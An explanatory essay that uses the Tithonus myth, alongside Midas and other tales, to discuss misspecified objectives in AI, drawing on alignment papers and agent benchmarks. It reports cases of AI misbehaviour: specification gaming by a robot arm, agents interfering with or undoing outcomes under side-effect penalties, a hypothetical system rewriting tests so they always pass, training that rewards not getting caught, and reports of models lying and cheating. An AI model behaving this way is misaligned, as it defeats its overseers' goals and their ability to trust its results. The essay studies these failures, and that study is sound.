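# Tithonus: immortality without youth as a parable of a misspecified wish

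## The myth, Tennyson's poem and the words of the wish

In Greek myth, Tithonus was a Trojan prince whom Eos, goddess of the dawn, carried off to be her lover. Eos asked Zeus, king of the gods, to make him immortal, and Zeus did. She did not think to ask that he stay young, so he went on ageing for ever.

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have cited the story because an AI system works towards a goal that somebody has stated, and the statement can leave out something that the person wanted. Eos got exactly what she asked for. Some readers blame her incomplete request, others blame Zeus, who should have understood what she meant, and others blame the wish for endless life, which they think would have gone wrong however it was worded. Each reading has support in some version of the tale, since poets changed who asked, who granted and what went wrong. Here, the *wisher* is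 whoever makes the request and the *granter* is whoever carries it out.

### The request in the Hymn to Aphrodite

The earliest full account is in lines 218 to 238 of the Homeric Hymn to Aphrodite, a Greek poem in Homer's style that scholars date to the seventh or sixth century BC. In Evelyn-White's translation, *Hymn 5 to Aphrodite*, Eos carries Tithonus off and then goes to ask Zeus "that he should be deathless and live eternally". The two halves of the wish, which the poem gives in reported speech, mean the same thing. Zeus bows his head, as he does in Homer to seal a promise, and grants the wish.

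Eos is at once called "too simple", because she did not think to ask for youth for Tithonus and to have old age stripped from him like a cast skin. Bodner and Nickel use a blunter phrase in *The Homeric Hymn to Aphrodite*, "Fool that she was".

For a long while Tithonus lives happily with Eos beside the streams of Ocean, at the ends of the earth. He has everything she wanted for him, including youth, which she had not asked for. When the first grey hairs appear on his head and chin, Eos stops coming to his bed, but she still looks after him in her house and gives him fine clothes, ordinary food and ambrosia, the food of the gods. Later, when he can no longer move or lift his limbs, she decides it is best to lay him in a room and close its shining doors.

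Only his voice is left. In Evelyn-White's version he "babbles endlessly", which suggests that his mind has gone. Bodner and Nickel write that his voice "continues to flow without end", which leaves the state of his mind open. In the Greek, his voice simply flows without limit. The poet does make clear that his once supple limbs have lost their strength.

The lines just before these (202 to 217) tell of another beautiful Trojan, Ganymede, whom Zeus carried off to pour nectar for the gods. Ganymede's father, Tros, grieved, not knowing where his son had gone, until Zeus took pity on him, gave him a team of immortal horses and sent Hermes to tell him that the boy would be "deathless and unageing, even as the gods". Early Greek poets use this paired phrase (*athanatos kai agērōs*) to describe the full condition of a god. Eos's request also begins with "deathless", but it repeats that idea in other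 words where the formula has "unageing", so she asks for only half of what the formula describes.

That comparison counts against Zeus as well as Eos. In the poem, Zeus made Ganymede, his own favourite, ageless without being asked, so he knew that a lasting companion needs youth as well as immortality.

### Who tells the story, and why

Aphrodite, the goddess of love, is the one who judges Eos a fool, not the poem's narrator, and she has an interest in the matter. Zeus has made her fall in love with a mortal, the Trojan Anchises, so that she can no longer mock the other gods for their affairs with humans. She has seduced him disguised as a Phrygian princess and now appears as herself. Terrified, Anchises begs her not to leave him to a "palsied life among men", since he believes that a man who has slept with a goddess does not stay healthy. She tells him not to be afraid and that they will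 have a son, Aeneas. Then she tells him about two men of his own family whom gods have loved, Ganymede and Tithonus.

Aphrodite concludes that she would not choose an immortality like that of Tithonus for Anchises. In the Greek, the line in which she rejects it (240) repeats word for word the line in which Eos asked for it (221). She then says that she would have no grief if Anchises could be her husband and live for ever with his present looks and build, which is the kind of immortality Eos should have asked for. As it is, she says, old age will soon envelop him.

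Commentators have often asked why Aphrodite does not ask Zeus to give Anchises both immortality and youth, since she knows exactly which mistake to avoid. The classicist Maravela, in *Tongue-tied Aphrodite*, answers by looking at the purpose of the two stories in Aphrodite's speech. Speakers in Homer usually tell a myth to persuade someone to act, but Anchises has no decision to make. Aphrodite is explaining her own decision to leave without him, and she avoids mentioning the one step that would change it, a visit to Zeus, who has just humiliated her. Because Eos has already made that visit in the story, Aphrodite can treat the outcome as settled without discussing her own case.

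Maravela goes further and argues that the whole scene of the request arose from the needs of this speech. The poet certainly adjusted other details. In the *Iliad* the gods together carry off Ganymede, while in the Hymn Zeus acts alone, as Aphrodite does with Anchises. The *Iliad* also puts Tithonus in the same generation as Anchises, which would leave him no time to have grown old already. The other early poems on Tithonus are about his love affair or his ageing, and their surviving lines contain no botched request. Because so little early poetry survives, this is an inference from silence. Henryk Podbielski has suggested instead that the poet copied the scene from an epic in which Eos begs Zeus on behalf of her son Memnon. On either account, the incomplete wish may be a later addition to an older tale about a man who grew old beside a goddess.

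### How the blame moves in other ancient versions

Sappho, who composed on Lesbos around 600 BC, tells that older kind of tale. Her poem on old age survives on two damaged papyri. Obbink explains in *Sappho Fragments 58–59* that one, in Cologne, preserves the earlier part of the lines and the other, in Oxford, preserves the ends. The singer's hair has turned white and her knees no longer carry her. She complains, then stops herself because a human being cannot become ageless. Her word for "ageless" is the one the Hymn's poet applies to Ganymede and Eos leaves out of her request. As proof, she gives Tithonus, whom Eos carried to the ends of the earth when he was young and handsome. Grey old age caught him even though he had an immortal wife.

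In these lines nobody makes a request, Zeus does not appear, and nobody is to blame. The point does not even require Tithonus to be immortal. Edmunds, in *Tithonus in the “New Sappho” and the Narrated Mythical Exemplum*, takes him simply as an illustration of the maxim that mortals inevitably grow old. Edmunds also thinks the poem continued after Tithonus, because early Greek poets who tell a myth to make a point normally return to their own situation afterwards. He expects that Sappho ended by consoling herself. Scholars still dispute where the poem ends.

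Mimnermus, an elegiac poet of the seventh century BC, comes closer to blaming the giver. In a two-line fragment, someone "gave" Tithonus an imperishable evil, old age, which is more dreadful than death. Here old age is itself the gift, not the result of a flawed request. The end of the line is missing, so the fragment doesn't establish that the giver was Zeus, as many readers would like. Maravela notes that some editors have filled the gap with his name and another with the word for "always".

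In the version by Hieronymus of Rhodes, from the third century BC, Tithonus himself asks Eos for immortality but forgets to ask for agelessness, and Eos cannot correct the mistake afterwards. In a Greek note by the Byzantine scholar John Tzetzes, printed in Cook's *The Daughters of Kekrops* (1940), nobody makes a request. Eos makes Tithonus deathless herself but forgets to make him unageing too, so the error lies in how she carries out the gift rather than in the wording of a wish. The Roman poet Propertius also has Tithonus grow old, but his Eos does not shut him away. She goes on embracing him and blames the gods for his fate.

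In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the Sibyl, the prophetess of Cumae, makes the same oversight. She recalls that Apollo desired her and offered her anything she chose. She pointed to a heap of dust and asked for as many birthdays as it had grains, but forgot to ask for youth. Apollo understood what she had left out, and offered her unending youth as well if she would sleep with him. She refused, and when she tells the story she has lived seven hundred years and has three hundred left. *Titone, Eos e le cicale* (D'Orlando, 2023) compares her with Tithonus, since both ask for long life or have it asked for them, and both wither until little more than a voice remains.

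In several ancient versions, Tithonus escapes endless ageing when Eos turns him into a cicada, an insect that Greeks associated with ceaseless song. The earliest known source is Hellanicus of Lesbos, a fifth-century BC historian whose version survives only in a report by a commentator on the *Iliad*. Later writers add that Tithonus had grown so old that he slept in a basket like a baby. Cook accepts the Greek scholar J. T. Kakridis's argument that the cicada belonged to the myth from early on and that the Hymn's poet deliberately left it out while keeping phrases that presuppose it. The Hymn leaves Tithonus behind closed doors, with an endless voice and no strength in his limbs. The voice and the closed room would certainly suit a caged insect, but D'Orlando is right that the Hymn contains no explicit transformation.

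In the Hymn, Zeus shows no jealousy or any other motive, but modern retellers have made him the culprit. *The Tithonus Option is Not an Option*, an essay from Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for research against ageing, opens with a version in which Zeus resents his rival and, out of spite, grants the wish literally. This makes the story a neater fable about a malicious genie.

### Tennyson's "Tithonus"

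Alfred Tennyson drafted his poem in 1833 as "Tithon", soon after the death of his friend Arthur Hallam. He revised it for the *Cornhill Magazine*, which published it as *Tithonus* in February 1860. The poem is a dramatic monologue in which the old man speaks to the dawn goddess just before she leaves him for the day.

In Tennyson's poem, as in Hieronymus, Tithonus makes the wish himself. "I ask'd thee, 'Give me immortality,'" he reminds the goddess. She granted it without Zeus, smiling "Like wealthy men who care not how they give." She is generous, gives without thinking and loses nothing by it, but she is neither hostile nor bound by the letter of a request. Her own attendants, the Hours, goddesses of passing time, were indignant at the gift. They could not kill him, so they wore him down, and he lives on beside her, "Immortal age beside immortal youth".

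Tithonus never says in the monologue that he regrets forgetting to ask for youth. Readers who know the Hymn supply that thought for him. He complains about the thing he asked for, the "cruel immortality" that consumes him. When he asks why a man should want to "vary from the kindly race of men", or to go past the point where all should stop, he is questioning the desire itself rather than how he phrased it. He envies the "happy men that have the power to die".

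Tithonus now asks the goddess to take back her gift, release him and return him to the ground. He does not ask for his youth back. She weeps on his cheek and leaves without answering. He fears that a saying he learnt on earth may be true: "The Gods themselves cannot recall their gifts." Tennyson leaves unclear whether she is unable or unwilling to undo the gift.

In another passage, Tithonus remembers being young and watching the dawn form around the goddess, feeling his blood warm as the sky reddened and hearing her whisper while she kissed him. He remembers it as something that happened to a man with another heart and other eyes, and her light is now cold to him. He no longer wants what he wanted when he made the wish, so even a wish worded to satisfy him then might have failed him later.

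### Midas, and some terms

Writers on AI usually cite the myth of Midas instead. In Ovid's version, also in the *Metamorphoses*, King Midas of Phrygia returns the lost satyr Silenus to the god Bacchus, who offers him any gift he likes. Midas asks that whatever his body touches turn to gold. Bacchus grants the wish, though he is sorry that Midas has not asked for something better. Midas tries the power on a twig, a stone and an apple and is delighted. But when he sits down to eat, the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to molten gold in his mouth. Hungry and frightened, he begs for mercy, and Bacchus sends him to wash the power off in the river Pactolus.

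Many people remember Midas's daughter turning to gold when he hugs her. The familiar version of that scene, which is not in Ovid, comes from Nathaniel Hawthorne's *A Wonder-Book for Girls and Boys* (1851), a collection of myths retold for children.

An *objective* is the goal that people give an AI system, as a formula, a score or an instruction in words. A request or an objective is *misspecified* if a granter can fulfil it as stated without giving the wisher what they want. The wishes in both stories are misspecified. A request is *underspecified* if it fails because it leaves out something the wisher cares about. The missing feature is the *omitted attribute*, which for Eos is youth. *Literal granting* means doing what the words say and nothing that they merely imply.

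Eos's wish is a clear case of underspecification, while Midas's is less clear. The word "whatever" in his wish covers too much, though one could also say that he left out an exception for food, and the boundary between asking too broadly and omitting something is not sharp. The two wishes differ more clearly in how they lead to harm. The golden touch harms Midas directly, and he finds out at his next meal. Zeus's gift only keeps Tithonus alive. The harm comes from ageing, which was already under way, and Eos sees no sign of trouble until his first grey hair.

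A robotics example resembles Eos's mistake. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. A fuller objective would have required the block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one, and Krakovna and colleagues remark that a designer can easily miss one such condition. Here the omitted attribute was the block's orientation. The parallel with Zeus is imperfect, because training had steered the arm towards whatever earned the reward most easily, while Zeus, in the Hymn, simply nods in assent.

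Writers on AI seldom mention Tithonus, though Douglas Summers-Stay is one of the few who have. Midas is the more typical example. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for the AI company DeepMind, use him to introduce the problem of misspecified objectives, as did Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2025 and Zhu in 2026. *AI Alignment*, published online by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts him next to *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which wishes come true in terrible ways. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, reports that the AI researcher Stuart Russell compares setting a robot's objective to the Midas myth. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, written for beginners, lists Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, genies and golems.

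## The view that the request was incomplete

On this view, Eos got what she asked for, and everything that went wrong came from her failure to ask for lasting youth as well. If she had, Zeus could have granted Tithonus the same immortality without the misery, so the view doesn't need to assume that Zeus was cruel. The word she left out was half of a stock phrase, and the wording of the request was the only part of the affair she controlled.

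### How an omission can cost everything

Russell (2014) put the argument in general form in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for Edge.org. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Because the objective ignores the omitted variables, the system will change one of them enormously for even a tiny gain in one of the k. Russell compares this to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and Midas. The word "often" is needed because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only if moving it helps with the ones that count.

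Suppose a granter has 100 units to split between length of life, L, and vigour, V, and the true value of a life is L × V. An even split gives the highest possible value, 50 × 50 = 2,500. If the objective includes only L, the granter puts all 100 units into length, and the value is 100 × 0 = 0.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when losses of this kind are bound to happen. In their model, a human cares about a list of attributes and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits how much of them the world can hold at once, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The human can act only through a robot and gives it a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows, in a way the human cannot predict.

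Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, or 20 in total. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer optimises only revenue and engagement quality. Putting everything into those two gives about 7.1 of each, or 14.1 in total. As the system optimises them, true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that it ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the designer optimises.

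They first prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which any omission becomes arbitrarily costly:

- For every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that is either impossible or bad.
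- At least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough.

If the first condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings the human's utility down to or below any given level, however low. This happens regardless of which attributes the proxy includes or which algorithm the robot uses. The first condition is also necessary, because when it fails, a robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

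The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the amount of the constraint it uses up. The condition holds if three things are true: sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows; the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint; and each extra unit uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint. In the example of length and vigour, the wisher loses all 2,500 but no more, because vigour cannot fall below zero.

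*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives a statistical version of the argument, drawing on recent theorems about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The result depends on how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the error, meaning the gap between proxy and goal. Pushing the proxy harder remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal, but can become useless or harmful if they are more common in the error. Maier and colleagues think that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves free. That is a judgement about AI systems, and the theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions. Nobody can measure the error directly without already having the true goal in mathematical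 form.

### Youth that nobody took away

Zeus does not fit this picture very well. He maximises nothing, and Tithonus's youth fades by itself instead of paying for the extra years.

A second invented illustration is closer to the myth. Tithonus's vigour starts at 60 and falls by 1 a year until it reaches 0. Each year of life is worth his vigour that year minus 10, so a year with vigour below 10 is worse than no year. The last column gives what the total would have been if the granter had kept his vigour at 60.

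| Year | Vigour | Worth of that year | Total so far | Total with vigour held at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 11 | 1 | 1,275 | 2,500 |
| 60 | 1 | −9 | 1,230 | 3,000 |
| 183 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 9,150 |

From year 61 the total drops by 10 a year. It reaches zero in year 183 and goes on falling for ever.

The first example is a *trade-off*, in which the granter sacrifices the omitted attribute to get more of what the wisher asked for. The second is *neglect*, in which the granter leaves the omitted attribute alone and it declines. Neglect requires neither a powerful optimiser nor an attribute that can fall without limit, since vigour stops at zero and the passing years are enough to cause the harm. It is also harder to notice early on. The running total rises every year for half a century, and during that time a wisher who judged the gift by its results would have been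 pleased with it, as Eos was until the first grey hairs.

Russell's statement and the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are about trade-offs. They support the general claim that leaving something out can be ruinous, but they don't explain what happened to Tithonus. Midas, whose story opens Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, fits their model better because his gold comes directly at the expense of his food.

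### What "change nothing else" means

The difference matters most for remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed. They admit that it would be hard to build a robot that protects a large and unknown set of attributes.

In the paper's model, only the robot changes anything, so "keep it as it is" and "leave it alone" mean the same thing. They have opposite results for Tithonus, who stays young if Zeus keeps his vigour at its present level but withers if Zeus lets it take its natural course.

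Researchers who study side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system causes while doing its task, call this problem the choice of a *baseline*. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty from the system's reward at every step that grew with the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. They compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

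The first is the system's starting state. To test it, they built a toy sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The system only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the food. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Under two of the three distance measures they tried, the system took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, a behavior they call *interference*.

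The second baseline is the state the world would have reached if the system had done nothing. This prevents interference, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates a different problem, called *offsetting*. In another test, a vase is heading for the end of a belt, where it will break, and the system earns a reward for lifting it off. Saving the vase makes the world differ from the baseline, in which the vase is broken, so under several versions of the penalty the system collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

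The third baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing for just the latest step. It avoided both faults in these tests. Detecting delayed harm, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the system puts it on a belt, also requires a forecast of how events would unfold from each state.

Only the starting-state baseline protects Tithonus's youth, and it does so through interference, the behaviour that the researchers were trying to remove. It penalises the granter for letting him grow old just as it would for letting a man eat his lunch. The do-nothing baseline lets Tithonus age, because he would have aged anyway. It could also give the granter a reason to let him die. Without Zeus he would have died, much as the vase would have broken, so the granter would have this reason if it received a single reward for saving him and then a penalty for every year he outlived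 his natural span. With the third baseline, the granter incurs no penalty for his ageing, because ageing is what happens next at each step anyway.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later made this limitation explicit in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), writing that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which may not be safe. Bad outcomes that would have happened anyway don't count as the system's side effects, because the system did not cause them. The paper returns to the baseline in which the system does nothing from the very start, because the step-by-step version can miss delayed harm. In one example, a system has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the system closes the door behind it. Compared with a world in which the door never opened, the broken vase counts as damage. This baseline helps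 protect the vase, which would otherwise have stayed whole, but it would not protect Tithonus's youth, which he was going to lose whether or not Zeus acted. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also starts from the premise that baselines built on inaction do not always represent safe behaviour.

The same ambiguity affects a newer proposal. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) recommends machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine generally acts in a "minimally invasive" way, to avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know. If the machine doesn't yet know that Eos values youth, this caution alone would lead it to let Tithonus grow old.

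### Going back to ask again

The second remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is to let the human revise the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot ruins an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the human can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise one in the proxy. This guarantees an improvement if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, the world changes slowly enough and the human updates the proxy in time. If the robot also holds everything outside the proxy fixed, and each new proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state.

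Eos may have forgotten about youth because Tithonus had plenty of it when she made her wish, so a little more would have added almost nothing, while he had no immortality at all. A rule that favours whatever matters most at the moment would probably have produced the same request. Revising the request as his circumstances changed would have made the rule safe, because youth would have mattered more as it ran low, and Eos would have gone back to Zeus.

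Eos had time to make a second request, since ageing is slow, but she doesn't make one in the Hymn. In Hieronymus's version, a second request would not help. Russell jokes that when a genie grants three wishes, the third is always to undo the first two. Eos makes only one, and we don't know from the poem whether Zeus would have listened to another.

### A missing limit and a missing good

Midas's wish lacked a limit. If he had asked to turn things to gold only when he chose, he would have been both rich and fed. Eos, however, needed to ask for youth as well, because no smaller amount of immortality would have kept Tithonus young.

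A limit on his lifespan would still have spared him the worst. In the example of neglect, a life that ends after year 50 totals 1,275, the highest total possible with declining vigour. But Eos wanted a companion for ever, which a limit rules out. With vigour held at 60, every further year adds 50.

### Would one more clause have been enough?

Maravela quotes two commentators who wonder why Aphrodite makes no request for Anchises. Jenny Strauss Clay objects that Aphrodite need not make Eos's "foolish mistake" again, and S. Douglas Olson asks why she could not try the same thing "with the flaw in the plan corrected". Both assume that the plan had one flaw and that a goddess who knew about it could correct it. The poem gives them good grounds, since Ganymede is deathless and unageing, and nothing in the Hymn suggests that he suffers for it. Maravela adds that Zeus's record suggests he would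 have agreed to such a request.

Another myth shows that someone could be deathless and ageless and still have a life that Eos would not have wanted for Tithonus. In the *Library* attributed to Apollodorus, a handbook of Greek myth from the Roman period, the Moon falls in love with the beautiful Endymion. Zeus lets him choose whatever he likes, and he chooses to sleep for ever, deathless and ageless. A careful wisher might conclude that she should also ask for her lover to be awake. But the story is weak evidence of a loophole, because in this version Endymion asks for the sleep. It doesn't show that a god asked only to make someone deathless and ageless would be likely to give him such a life.

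In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the general case against adding clauses to a wish. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that repeatedly resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It has no mind and doesn't understand English. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is trapped inside. He identifies her to the device with a photograph and tells it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The device produces a future in which the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

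If the user rules out explosions, his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck instead. The device has a button for him to press if he regrets the result, and it avoids any future in which he presses it. But when he reaches for the button after the explosion, a burning beam falls on him first. Even if he specified that his mother must survive, he would still have said nothing about burns, terror, or what else might be lost in saving her. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

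The argument holds for a device that searches all possible routes to an outcome and selects among them only by the stated condition. With such a device, the wisher can forbid only the disasters she thinks of, and people tend to overlook the terrible routes because they would never consider taking them. So a wish can pass every test she can think of and still be unsafe.

Still, the list of necessary clauses need not be infinite. Yudkowsky himself says that a very long but finite description could capture all of a person's judgements. Each new clause can also be valuable on its own. In the example of neglect, adding youth turns an endless loss into an endless gain, whatever other gaps remain. The danger also depends on how widely the granter searches for ways to grant the wish. The Outcome Pump will use a gas explosion if that scores well, while the Zeus of the Hymn nods and leaves the rest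 of the world as it was.

With a granter like that, the wisher can make a much easier check. She has to ask which of the things she values will decline if nobody looks after them, rather than imagine every strange route to the outcome she named. The check would not catch every mistake, and it would be little help against an Outcome Pump, but it would have caught Eos's, since everyone in the poem knows that mortals grow old.

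## The view that the granter should have understood

Eos did not ask that Tithonus stay young, but she also did not ask that he keep his shape, his speech or his affection for her, and for years he seems to have kept all three. Nobody calls her a fool for those other omissions, because any sensible listener would have taken those things for granted, and arguably the same is true of youth. Anyone who knew that she had carried off a handsome young man to be her lover knew that she wanted him to stay young. Zeus had already made Ganymede ageless without being asked, so he was well placed to grant Tithonus the youth she forgot to mention.

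Summers-Stay (2018), in *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, applied this reasoning to machines. The chapter lists Tithonus beside Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the genies of the Arabian Nights as examples of misspecified wishes. No command in ordinary language, however long, can contain every limit the speaker has in mind, so the listener must already know whatever it leaves out. A machine therefore needs to know what people want and what their words mean.

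In one of the chapter's examples, a boy hits a baseball through a window and his mother tells him not to do that again. She could mean that he must never hit a ball with a bat, never play near the house, never aim at that window or never move his arms. The boy knows that he would be angry if someone broke something of his, so he works out that he shouldn't throw a stick near a lamp either, even though she mentioned neither. Even the law, which people write as precisely as they can, needs lawyers and judges to extend it to new cases by analogy.

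Summers-Stay also considers simply telling a machine to avoid side effects, but rejects this shortcut. People welcome some side effects, so the machine would still have to identify the ones they mind. The baselines in the sushi and vase experiments had the same limitation, since none of them could distinguish unwelcome changes from welcome ones.

Still, a granter has some reason to keep to the literal words of a wish, because he might fill its gaps wrongly, and a wisher who relied on the wording may not notice. Zeus might say that he had no business deciding how another god's lover should age. That excuse is weak here, since Eos almost certainly wanted Tithonus to stay young, but it is stronger when the wisher's intent is harder to guess.

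### Ignorance, indifference and exploitation

A granter who fails to do what the wisher meant may not have known what that was. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump is purely ignorant, because it has no mind. Tennyson's goddess is closer to indifferent, since she could have worked out what would happen to Tithonus but didn't bother to.

In book 14 of the *Metamorphoses*, Apollo exploits what he knows to bargain with the Sibyl. She says he was already trying to win her over with gifts when he offered her a wish, and her failure to ask for youth gave him something more to offer.

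Learning more about Eos's hopes would help only a granter whose problem was ignorance. An indifferent granter would still grant the same wish, and an exploitative one would become more dangerous, because he would know how much she wanted Tithonus to stay young. Summers-Stay's argument is about ignorance, but Zeus in the Hymn is harder to classify. Ganymede's case makes ignorance unlikely, and nothing suggests that Zeus wanted anything from Eos, which leaves indifference or a habit of granting requests without thinking further.

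### Are language models literal?

As a remedy, Summers-Stay's chapter proposed letting machines learn common sense from large collections of text. A program gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. At the time the results were patchy. The vector for "safe" was close to those for "unsafe" and "dangerous", which appear in similar sentences. When Summers-Stay asked which bird is to a strawberry as a blue jay is to a blueberry, the program returned more blue jays, several other birds and a raccoon, but not the expected answer, the red cardinal.

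Language models, which learn by predicting vast amounts of text, have gone far beyond this. They also change an older argument about machines that take their goals literally. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described programmers who write a goal such as happiness in code. The finished machine may understand that they meant something else, but it pursues what they wrote. Developers can now start with a model that already has a good working grasp of happiness and use that when they set the goal, though they still have to make the system act on it.

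Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, reports that many researchers now treat the literal genie almost as a joke. They point out that a language model asked to help make paperclips helps in a normal human way. Byrnes broadly accepts this about current models but expects the genie to return. His reason concerns where a system's abilities come from. A language model first learns to continue human writing, so by default it writes what a person would write in a similar situation, and it picks up human habits and desires along with the skill. Byrnes attributes roughly 99% of a model's competent behaviour to this imitation. Later training with rewards mostly favours some of the existing patterns over others.

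Byrnes expects future AI to work more like a human brain and to acquire its goals from rewards alone. Programmers would have to write the reward as code, and the system would come to want what the code rewards, whatever the programmers meant. For example, a system that earns points when its program passes a set of tests can earn them by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes predicts that this kind of AI would be indifferent to people, in the sense used above. It might understand them very well without caring whether they get what they want, just as someone can see a man queueing for ice cream and know what he wants without wanting it for him.

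An obvious reply is to train a second model on examples of good and bad behaviour and use it to assign the rewards. Byrnes thinks this works for language models only because developers optimise gently against the second model. A more powerful learner would find bad behaviour that the second model mistakenly rewards. The rewards would also fit two lessons equally well, "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught".

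Evidence from today's chatbots cannot refute a forecast about machines that nobody has built. But part of the argument applies to present systems, because developers also train language models on tasks with checkable answers and reward any output that passes the check. Byrnes suspects that this training erodes the good behaviour models learn from human text. His evidence is thin, consisting partly of general argument and partly of users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more.

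### What agents do when a request leaves something out

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Several research teams have tested agents by removing part of a complete request.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote 48 tasks in seven versions each. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored task completion and compliance with the constraints separately, and counted a run as a success only if it passed both. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which the agent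 asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete request.

| Version of the request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
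| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row is closest to Eos's case. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work as often as before, but every finished run broke a rule that the full request would have stated. An agent that lacks a goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, but it can keep working when a constraint is missing. Agents therefore seldom asked about missing constraints, and the estimated gain from asking was small.

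Huang and colleagues judged the agents by rules that nobody had given them and deliberately put restricted tools within reach, so the 4.7% figure does not measure disobedience. A considerate person might have guessed some of those rules, but probably not all. Even an unclear mention of the constraints raised compliance to 46.6%, which means many of the agents could respect a limit once something drew attention to it.

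In other tests, agents did get answers. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks and gave the agents a simulated user, a language model that would supply the missing information when asked. In 100 of these tasks, agents had to choose and use software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the complete version of each in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions without the user and 78% with the user available. GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 74%, and asked at least one question in 97% of its trials. On a set of software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the wide variation in the rates matters more than their exact values.

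How often an agent asks questions also depends on what it is told about its user. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was present and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 trials. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124, and the user's answers improved its work less. Questions take time to answer, so a granter who checked every detail would be tiresome.

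Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three agents that search the literature and write long reports. They gave the agents full questions and versions with details such as the period, the place or the technical term removed or blurred. The reduced questions led to reports that served the user's needs less well, but the citations supported the claims about as accurately as before, so checking the references would not reveal the problem. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, those runs lost more quality than the runs where the agents showed no sign of noticing, possibly because the gaps they noticed were harder to guess.

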